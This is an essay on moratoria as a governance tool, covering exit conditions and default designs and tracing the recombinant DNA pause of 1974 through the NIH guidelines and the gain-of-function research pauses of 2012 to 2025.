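# Moratoria as a governance tool: pausing a technology by default, and lifting the pause later

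## What a moratorium is and what it means to pause by default

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional ban on a specified activity. States have declared moratoria on nuclear tests and commercial whaling, funding agencies on certain experiments, and scientists, companies and cities on technologies that worried them. "Pause" is the everyday word for a moratorium. A moratorium differs from an ordinary ban in that somebody expects, or at least claims to expect, to decide the matter later.

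The word "moratorium" comes from the Latin *mora*, meaning delay, and Merriam-Webster dates its first known English use to 1875. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) traces it to Roman law, under which an emperor could issue an edict giving a debtor more time to pay. The debtor still owed the money, but the creditor had to wait for it. A moratorium on an activity likewise postpones the matter without settling it. Herzog and Parson place such moratoria between consent and prohibition, because the activity may later be permanently banned, resume as before, or resume under new limits.

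A ban stays in place unless someone reopens the question, while a regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. In practice, people blur these distinctions, sometimes deliberately. Encyclopedia.com defines a moratorium as a temporary prohibition but illustrates it with an indefinite prohibition on drift nets. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission then considering human cloning, Cook-Deegan (1997) remarked that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

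The distinction matters when the facts change. Cook-Deegan's example is germ-line gene therapy, meaning changes to human DNA that children inherit. The American committee that reviewed gene therapy had announced that it would not "at present" consider such proposals, while Germany had made the practice a crime. In 1995 researchers proposed something that the drafters of these rules had not foreseen. They would move the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg so that her child would not inherit a disease carried in her mitochondria, small cell structures with their own genes. The American committee could have considered such a proposal after announcing a change of policy, but the German parliament would have had to amend a criminal statute.

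### Scope, actors and exit conditions

Herzog and Parson specify a moratorium by its scope (the activities it covers), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its exit conditions (what must happen for it to end). An invented case shows how much each of these matters. The joint council of a county's ten towns wants to stop parcel deliveries by drone after noise complaints and a crash in a schoolyard.

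The council first has to define which flights the moratorium covers. A ban on "all drones" would also ground those used by the fire brigade and by roofers who inspect chimneys from the air. If the ban covers only "parcel flights over homes", companies can still run test flights over fields, which the council needs to learn how loud and unreliable the machines are. The council might later let medicine deliveries resume while other parcels stay grounded, which is called a carve-out. Real proposals vary widely in scope. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate to counter warming. All of them covered large-scale deployment, the strictest also covered the smallest field experiments, and a few were vague enough to include computer modelling.

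The council could bind the delivery companies by ordinance and fine any that flew. The companies could instead agree among themselves to stop, but then they could do little more than criticise a company that broke the agreement. Herzog and Parson make the same distinction between groups that bind themselves and authorities that bind others. A government can also withhold funding, though research may continue with private money. Cook-Deegan found that for most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and the riskier kinds of fetal research. The work moved to private centres that relied on clinical fees and donations. By 1988 an advisory office of Congress was pointing out that, by refusing to fund the research, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

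Part of that American pause was a de facto moratorium, which is a pause that no one formally enacts and that results from approvals not being given. Federal regulations allowed funding for in vitro fertilisation research only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The board closed in 1980 and successive health secretaries failed to replace it, so nobody could get the required approval.

Exit conditions come in several kinds. The drone pause might have an expiry date, say two years away, and lapse then unless the council renews it. It might end when the national aviation authority publishes a noise standard, which the towns do not control and which may never happen. It might end on a finding, say that drones crash less than once in 100,000 flights. That condition works only if the pause's scope leaves out test flights, since they are the only source of the finding. Or the towns might vote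 to end the pause. If lifting it takes seven towns out of ten, any four can keep it going indefinitely, whereas with an expiry date the pause's supporters need the votes to renew it. The replacement rules are the permanent rules the council writes for when the drones return.

A written exit condition does not guarantee an exit. Herzog and Parson note that such conditions often work as shared expectations, which the people in charge at the time may or may not honour. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, argues that moratoria are hard to undo partly because people later remember them as stricter than they were. Its example is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which only invited governments to consider guidance against climate engineering and explicitly left room for some small-scale research. Herzog and Parson count that decision among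 their eighteen moratorium proposals.

### Three purposes

Herzog and Parson found little earlier scholarship on moratoria. Most of it described a single moratorium, and by their count no study drew on more than two. (They credit Cook-Deegan with two cases, though he compared three areas: fetal research, recombinant DNA and germ-line gene therapy.) In *Moratoria in International Politics*, Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2012) compared the European Union's halt on genetically modified products with the moratorium on commercial whaling. They concluded that both officially postponed a decision until more research was done, but that in practice the EU halt served to calm a political dispute and the whaling moratorium served to condemn the killing of whales.

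Herzog and Parson reviewed twelve cases, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and sorted them by the purpose of the moratorium.

A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a danger and bring it under control. It suits an activity that could cause severe harm, has poorly understood risks, and is growing so fast that one laboratory or company holding back alone would make no difference. It should end when the risk assessment and new controls are good enough that people both inside and outside the field consider it prudent to resume. Those engaged in the activity may well support the pause, some because they share the worry and others because they would rather restrain themselves than have a legislature do it. Herzog and Parson treat two cases as clear examples of this type. They judge the recombinant DNA pause highly effective and the first pause on dangerous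 virus research too generous to the researchers.

In a principled-conflict moratorium, at least some opponents think the activity is wrong in itself. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes, so they settle for a pause, which people with narrower safety concerns can also support. No condition for lifting the pause will satisfy both sides, because opponents want one that is nearly impossible to meet and supporters of the activity want an easy one. But the pause can allow time for the source of the dispute to disappear. Herzog and Parson cite fetal research, where scientists found sources of stem cells other than embryos and some of the work moved to less contested areas.

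In a bargaining moratorium, parties negotiating a deal agree to hold off on something that each is tempted to do but that would ruin the talks, such as testing another weapon or drilling in an oil field whose division is still under discussion. The pause should end when they reach agreement, but it can also continue after they no longer need one. By the 1940s, seven states had claimed territory in Antarctica, and three of them had overlapping claims. The states froze the dispute so that they could agree on everything else, and they never had to settle it.

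Seven of the twelve cases each fit a single type. The other five are mixtures and are often more instructive. When states suspended the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea, they commissioned risk assessments, as a risk-management pause requires. The results were ambiguous, and each side quoted them against the other. The assessments had little to do with the eventual permanent ban, which opponents secured by making dumping unattractive even to its former defenders. The moratorium on mining in Antarctica is officially based on environmental risk, but a proposal to end it triggers five more years of delay, during which states could bargain over who may mine where.

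The twelve cases are spread over three types, so each type has very few. Herzog and Parson suggest that people engaged in an activity will never support a principled-conflict moratorium against it, but only one of their cases, fetal research, is purely of that type. A moratorium's purpose is also hard to establish, because parties disagree about it and sometimes misstate it, as Lieberman, Gray and Groom found in both of their cases. The scheme is most useful for checking whether a pause's exit condition matches its purpose. If the decisive opponents believe that an activity is wrong, a pause meant to last until a safety study reports will probably continue after the study is done.

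### Four ways to set the default

The pause described so far applies equally to everyone it covers. But many organisations consist of member groups with some power to decide for themselves, such as states in a union, schools in a district or teams in a software project. Such an organisation also has a choice about the default, which is what happens to a member that takes no action.

Suppose two of the ten towns want delivery drones enough to hold a vote to allow them, two dislike drones enough to hold a vote against them, and the other six never take up the subject. Even with the towns' opinions unchanged, the number that allow drones will differ greatly depending on how the county writes its rule.

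| Design | A town that does nothing | Step open to a town | Towns with drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause binding all | has no drones | none | 0 of 10 |
| A pause that members may leave | has no drones | vote to allow them | 2 of 10 |
| A permission that members may refuse | has drones | vote to keep them out | 8 of 10 |
| A pause binding only those who adopt it | has drones | vote to join the pause | 8 of 10 |

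People use "opt-out" for both of the middle designs, although the two are opposites. Suppose a county lets its towns opt out of its decision on drones. A town that opts out gets drones if the county has paused them, and is rid of them if the county has permitted them. The six silent towns, which decide the overall result, go without drones in the first case and have them in the second. It is clearer to say "opt-out from the pause" or "opt-out from the permission". A default pause binds every member unless the member takes a step to escape it, so it comes with an opt-out from the pause.

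The arrangements in the last two rows of the table give the same count and have the same effect on the silent towns, but they differ in what the county has decided. Under a permission, the county has approved drones, and a town that keeps them out relies on a right of refusal to which the county may attach conditions. The county has approved nothing under an opt-in pause, which binds only the towns that adopt it, and each town keeps whatever powers it had.

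A moratorium can apply in some states and not in others. The European Union has approved genetically modified crops for cultivation while some member states kept them out of their fields. International treaties mostly bind only the states that join them. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, an agreement on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment against climate engineering in the oceans, with an exception for legitimate research on fertilising the sea. Neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the Protocol, which Herzog and Parson give as one reason the amendment has limited practical effect.

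People who favor pausing a technology by default usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This answers the demand for proof before action, but it helps less when waiting is also dangerous. Herzog and Parson note that climate engineering could do great harm but could also limit the great harm of warming, so it is unclear which course is the cautious one. They add that someone who takes precaution to its extreme is hard to distinguish from someone who opposes the technology on principle, because no assessment ever removes all uncertainty.

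### The nine cases

The nine cases run from recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources, in 1974 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in late 2026. In most of them a pause took effect, so there is a record of who complied and what ended it. The frontier AI case consists largely of proposals and promises. Herzog and Parson also left out moratoria that were only proposed. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often a call for a pause fails to produce one. Two of the cases concern long-established activities. People had hunted whales for centuries before the moratorium, and nuclear power was an established industry when American states began to halt new plants. These two are included because of how the pauses were designed. Whaling states could escape a worldwide pause by lodging an objection, and the American laws made new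 reactors wait for an outside event, a solution to the problem of nuclear waste.

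## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause of 1974 and its relaxation

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. Talbot, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, describes the method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Besides their main chromosome, many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with similarly cut DNA from a fly, a frog or a person. Some loops close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, and whenever a bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The foreign piece adds less than a thousandth to the bacterium's DNA, but the bacteria can produce a single gene in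 large amounts, and sometimes also the protein it encodes, such as human insulin.

The worry came largely from the choice of bacterium. Researchers mostly used *Escherichia coli* K-12, a laboratory strain isolated from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a worker swallowed a few K-12 cells carrying genes from a tumour virus, those genes might spread from one person's gut to another's.

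*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of NIH, begins its account of the controversy with one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to a virus that infects bacteria, and then to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the last step. The techniques were still cumbersome, so one laboratory's restraint did much to delay such experiments.

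In 1972 researchers found an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that pieces from any two organisms will join. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, described what it could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The next morning the participants took about half an hour to vote for a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the academy to set up a study committee.

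### The Berg letter

The academy gave the job to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July eleven scientists, including Boyer and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, did so in print. People often compare their letter with the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

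- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that they did not already have. This type also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself inside a cell.

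The pause did not cover a third kind of experiment, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The signers noted that many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses, and asked colleagues only to weigh such plans carefully. Most recombinant DNA work was therefore never paused, although later accounts often describe a halt to the whole field.

The pause was to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signers set no expiry date and named nobody to judge whether either condition had been met, but they asked for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave everyone a date to work towards. They also asked NIH to form an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the pause might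 cause researchers to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

The signers had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists complied. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that every scientist observed the pause, although many protested. The letter did not provide for inspections, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. But there is some direct evidence of restraint. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, promised in a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues that he would stop type 1 experiments he had already begun. It must have helped that Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had just shown how well the technique worked, had signed the letter and were giving up experiments of their own.

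### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg drew up the final guest list of about 150 molecular biologists, roughly 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

The meeting began badly for those who wanted clear rules. A working group on plasmids presented a long classification of experiments and precautions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked for a show of hands from members of the group who had handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted they probably had too little experience. Watson then called for ending the pause without adopting the group's restrictions. Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the Gordon Conference letter, asked him what had changed in six months.

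The meeting produced a new way to limit the hazards but very little new knowledge of them. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses that researchers have weakened so that they cannot live outside the laboratory. That night a group of specialists designed a safer virus on paper. The letter's second condition for ending the pause, a way to prevent spread, now looked achievable, though the first remained unmet.

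On the third evening, one of the lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their research. By Fredrickson's account, the scientists left that session more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. In the morning Brenner proposed a vote on whether work should proceed with safeguards because "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. At noon the meeting approved the whole statement, with four or five votes against, including those of Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the Berg letter.

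*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work go ahead under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The safeguards were to be strict at first and loosen as knowledge improved. Three kinds of experiment stayed on hold: those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those with toxin genes, and those using more than ten litres of culture to grow bacteria able to make harmful products.

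When the pause ended after seven months, Type 2 experiments with virus DNA could resume if done in a fairly secure laboratory with weakened bacteria. Similar precautions now also applied to experiments with ordinary DNA from mammals and birds, which the Berg letter had left to each scientist's judgement. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Asilomar as extending the moratorium, but this is true only of the experiments left on hold.

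### The rules that replaced the pause

The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. It then spent most of a year on detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on June 23, 1976. The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded. In its announcement, NIH (1976) acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

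The guidelines combined two scales. The first, for physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was like a hospital laboratory that grows samples from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and at P3 air flowed only inward, so the whole room worked like a fume hood. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The second scale, EK1 to EK3, rated the containment provided by the bacteria themselves. Ordinary E. coli K-12 with suitable plasmids counted as EK1. An EK2 system used a weakened strain, such as one that needed nutrients scarce in nature, and had passed laboratory tests. EK3 also required tests in animals to confirm the containment.

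Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, works through the example of bird DNA. Suppose a biologist wants the chicken gene for a protein in egg white. The quickest method is a "shotgun" experiment, in which she chops up all the chicken's DNA, puts the fragments into bacteria and looks for the bacteria that received the right one. Because nobody knows what else is among the fragments, she needs P3 and EK2. If she first purifies the gene to 99 per cent and shows that no harmful genes are present, she may drop one level on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she has a colony descended from a single bacterium, has thoroughly characterised the DNA it carries and has good evidence that it is harmless, she can continue at P2 and EK1.

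Other sources of DNA started at different containment levels. Most plant DNA needed only P2 and EK1. A shotgun experiment with DNA from primates, whose viruses are more likely to infect people, needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

Some experiments that the guidelines allowed were impossible at first. The chicken experiment required EK2 bacteria, which nobody could use until the director of NIH had certified them. By January 1977 he had approved a handful of EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system. Researchers without access to one of the few P4 laboratories therefore could not work with primate DNA. For them the guidelines amounted to a moratorium, although their work was not on the official list of forbidden experiments.

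That official list prohibited six kinds of work. The first three were work with DNA from dangerous pathogens such as the smallpox and Lassa viruses, work with genes for potent toxins, and changes likely to make a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species. The list also prohibited any release of recombinant organisms into the environment, and cultures of more than ten litres if the DNA was known to make harmful products, though the committee could grant exceptions to the rule on cultures. The sixth entry restored a part of the original pause that Asilomar had lifted. It barred researchers from giving microbes a drug resistance they were not known to acquire naturally, if doing so might make a drug less useful against disease. Britain's guidelines, which appeared at about the same time, prohibited no experiments outright.

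### Cambridge stops its universities

On the evening of the NIH announcement, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council then called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the problem. Shotgun experiments on chickens had to wait, but those on most plants could continue.

The board's members were a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. They met in public twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists from both universities, staged debates between rival proposals and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The universities had good reason to take the board seriously, because the city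 might ban the research completely if the board did not produce rules the council could accept.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in February, which ended the moratorium. The city gained its own biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. It later became known as Genetown because it was a centre of the biotechnology industry.

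Unlike the Berg letter, the Cambridge pause had a fixed length, a body assigned to write the replacement rules, and a penalty if it failed. Seven newcomers to the subject spent months arriving at nearly the same rules as NIH, but the council could make those rules compulsory throughout the city, which NIH had no power to do. Other towns, including Princeton, Amherst and Berkeley, also made the NIH guidelines compulsory, as did the states of New York and Maryland.

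### Congress and the companies

NIH had no authority over privately funded industry. Only recipients of federal money had to follow its guidelines, as US officials explained in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a document about faster patents. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a national law to cover everyone, and members of Congress introduced their own bills, sixteen that year by Talbot's count. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that the bills' proposals ranged from laboratory licences to a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete.

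None of the bills reached the floor of either house. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written while he still ran NIH, Fredrickson recalls inviting leading scientists to read selected passages, including the heavy penalties. They and their professional societies then lobbied hard, and Congress lost interest over the next year or so. Fredrickson had issued the guidelines earlier, in June 1976, before finishing the environmental assessment that federal law appeared to require, partly because towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. The informal pause had worked for seven months, but he adds that by then, sixteen months after Asilomar, the voluntary agreements made there were losing their hold on scientists.

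### Relaxation, 1978 to 1982

According to Fredrickson, within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had barely consulted specialists in infectious disease, who thought it very unlikely that K-12 could turn into an epidemic germ. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, over four times as long as the pause they replaced.

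The scientific case for loosening the guidelines emerged from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that the K-12 strain of E. coli is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. The advisory committee published a complete rewrite of the guidelines in September, and critics attacked some of the new containment levels at a hearing in December. NIH then held more meetings on viruses and plant diseases, published another draft, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had his department's chief lawyer hold one more hearing.

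Opponents had also gone to court. The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a judge to stop all recombinant DNA research. A second lawsuit sought to block a study NIH was planning to measure the risk. If it had succeeded, it would have prevented NIH from collecting some of the evidence needed to show whether the restrictions were justified. The government won that case in March 1978.

The revised guidelines came out in December 1978. They exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous and lowered the containment level for most others. They also set out a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee would debate and vote in public, and the director would decide. Califano enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes,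 the environment or public health. From then on NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. The main steps were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments in K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies; many researchers now notify only a local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host organisms, and less paperwork |
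| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A simpler set of rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

In 1976, the chicken experiment required a P3 laboratory and specially weakened bacteria. Five years later, it was exempt from the rules if the biologist used K-12. The local safety committees, which universities had set up to enforce them, had asked for this exemption.

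In April 1981 David Baltimore, a signer of the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed relaxing the guidelines further, into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the proposal, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules compulsory and required advance review of certain experiments. The committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3.

Talbot cites two kinds of evidence for the relaxation besides the experts' agreement. The first is a set of NIH-funded experiments on the risks. But NIH settled its plan for a full programme of these only in September 1979, nine months after the first big revision, so that revision must have relied heavily on expert judgement. The second is the experience of researchers, who by 1983 had been doing recombinant DNA experiments for over ten years and had made millions of recombinant colonies in thousands of laboratories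 without demonstrating an actual hazard. The lack of harm under strict containment does not prove that the containment was unnecessary, but the record after 1979 is stronger evidence, because no harm appeared even as NIH kept lowering the requirements.

Money was also at stake by then. Bacteria were making human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. Companies needed vats far larger than ten litres. They voluntarily submitted their plans to NIH, which approved large-scale production of all three substances. In January 1980 NIH added a section to the guidelines for companies that chose to comply, and 51 companies had registered safety committees by 1983.

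The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, gives these interests a much larger role than Talbot does. She argues that too much scientific uncertainty remained throughout for the facts alone to determine policy, and that pressure from industry and leading researchers helps explain why the controls were lifted. She compares the United States with Britain, where laboratory workers' unions had seats on the advisory committee. British policy differed from American policy until 1978, after which worries about international competition brought the two together. Her comparison is good evidence that politics affected the timing, but it does not show that the experts at Falmouth were wrong about K-12. Since scientific evidence and commercial pressure both favoured looser rules, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

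Despite Baltimore's efforts, the guidelines stayed in place. NIH reissued them in 1994, to remain in effect until further notice. According to Grace, however, they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research by 2015.

### Who should have decided

Science for the People circulated an open letter on the third morning of the Asilomar meeting, with bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists among its signers. They doubted that molecular biologists could wisely regulate the technology alone, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had also excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from the agenda. This left the question of laboratory accidents, which molecular biologists could plausibly claim to be the right people to answer.

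Even on that question the guest list was too narrow, as Anderson's show of hands suggested. It left out the specialists in infection who later argued that K-12 was safe. Their absence probably made the rules stricter than necessary, so self-government by scientists did not simply produce lenient rules for scientists.

In the scientists' defence, they stopped promising work before anyone had been hurt, and their colleagues complied. The pause ended in February 1975 on the basis of a vote and a promising idea for containment, while the hazards were still largely unknown. Scientists and officials relaxed the guidelines later, as evidence accumulated. By then outsiders had seats on the committee, and the public had hearings, a comment period and the courts. Fredrickson thought this process so exhaustive that no critic could complain of being left out.

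But the process dealt mostly with safety. Evidence that K-12 cultures were harmless could not settle whether anyone should alter human genes or build weapons with the technique, and both subjects eventually reached the NIH committee. In June 1982 the committee declined to add a ban on developing biological weapons with recombinant DNA, reasoning that a 1972 international treaty already covered them. By February 1990 it was discussing whether to extend an experiment in which doctors put a recombinant gene into cancer patients.

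## Research on making pathogens more dangerous: three pauses, 2012 to 2026

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. Such changes often happen in nature too (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*). Most of the research is uncontroversial, but people disagree about the small part that could make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers hope to learn which dangerous changes might arise naturally, so that health agencies can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics fear an accident, a theft, or someone copying the published results.

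In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found broad agreement that this research carries risks, but no such agreement on its practical value. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed thought the work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. GAO found no outbreak identified in the literature it reviewed as definitely having come from such research, though one expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that COVID-19 had.

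NIH's graded containment rules for recombinant DNA allowed scientists to do most experiments if their laboratory was secure enough. The disputes over gain-of-function research were about whether some experiments should be done at all.

### The flu researchers stop for 60 days, and then for a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 has killed many of the people it has infected but rarely spreads between people. American officials had funded the work and considered it vital for pandemic planning, but their own biosecurity advisers asked the journals to withhold details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how officials summoned Michael Imperiale,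 a Michigan virologist, to a conference room near Washington to read the two drafts. A foreign government considered one of them too risky to send by post or email.

On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the altered viruses they already had, but they would keep studying how natural strains spread. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and their safety measures, and to let governments and other organisations discuss it. They already supported the research and asked only for a discussion, whereas the signers of the Berg letter had asked for a better understanding of the hazards or a way to contain them.

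The 60 days ran out in March with the discussion unfinished. Experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February had favoured a longer pause and set no new end date. The researchers continued the pause, although nobody could have punished them for resuming. The American advisers changed their minds about publication after reading revised drafts, and both papers with the disputed results appeared by June, while the experiments were still on hold.

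Forty researchers declared the pause over on January 23, 2013. They said its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others, since several governments had reviewed their rules and the World Health Organization had issued safety guidance. They also asked colleagues not to restart the work in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for it, including the United States, or in American-funded projects abroad. The American government released its new rules on February 21, as Yandell reported at the time in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

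The researchers had announced an end date for the pause but ended up waiting for governments. They alone decided whether there had been enough discussion. Herzog and Parson judged this pause too generous to the researchers, which seems fair, although it lasted six times as long as the researchers had promised.

### The funding pause of 2014

Over the next year and a half, staff at American government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax, bird flu and smallpox. Lab Manager lists these accidents among the reasons for fearing an escape. On October 17, 2014, the White House announced that the government would release no new money for research expected to make three kinds of virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. These were influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The government asked researchers with existing grants or private money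 to stop such work voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural strains.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on such research. Until then, the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers wanted to give mice the disease to test treatments. Adapting a virus to mice makes it more harmful in a mammal, so the pause covered their work, although few people had been worried about it. NIH used the exemptions to correct mistakes of this kind one project at a time.

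For the review, NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, used it to prepare recommendations. In 2016 the board concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function studies, those that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, might need additional oversight. In January 2017 the White House science office told departments what such oversight should include. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted its own framework that December.

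NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, a little over three years after it began. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that scientists could again apply for money to make viruses more dangerous, with an extra layer of review before the final funding decision. The pause was set to last until the government adopted a policy, and it ended when HHS did so. Nobody had to show that the benefits of the research outweighed its risks, and experts still dispute whether they do.

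### Four projects in more than seven years

The 2017 framework covered research expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to kill or sicken many of them. Before NIH could fund such a project, a group at HHS weighed its risks and benefits and looked for safer ways to answer the same question.

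By July 2025, according to GAO, NIH had referred four projects to the HHS group. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding. NIH meanwhile supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the dangerous agents listed in a separate federal policy on "dual use" research, whose results someone could misuse. The framework covered few projects by comparison, though most of those 200 to 300 would not have counted as gain-of-function research of concern.

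Officials made only four referrals. The most worrying research may be rare, officials may have missed some projects, or the framework may have deterred researchers. A committee at NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) screened proposals first, and applicants could drop the part that would have triggered a referral. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because HHS published so little about its reviews. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to standardise the terms it used to identify projects for referral, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

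Critics thought officials were missing projects that needed review. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for altering the COVID-19 virus without asking the government's permission. The altered strain was less lethal than the original, but the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) argued that the uproar had exposed gaps in the rules. That December, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) called for a "policy reset". Early in 2023 the government's own biosecurity board said the framework could be read to cover only pathogens that were already dangerous enough to cause a pandemic, so researchers might make a milder one that dangerous without ever facing a review.

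The White House issued a replacement policy in May 2024. It extended special review to more studies than before, but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give it an A minus, but complained that the public would learn too little about the risky projects. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

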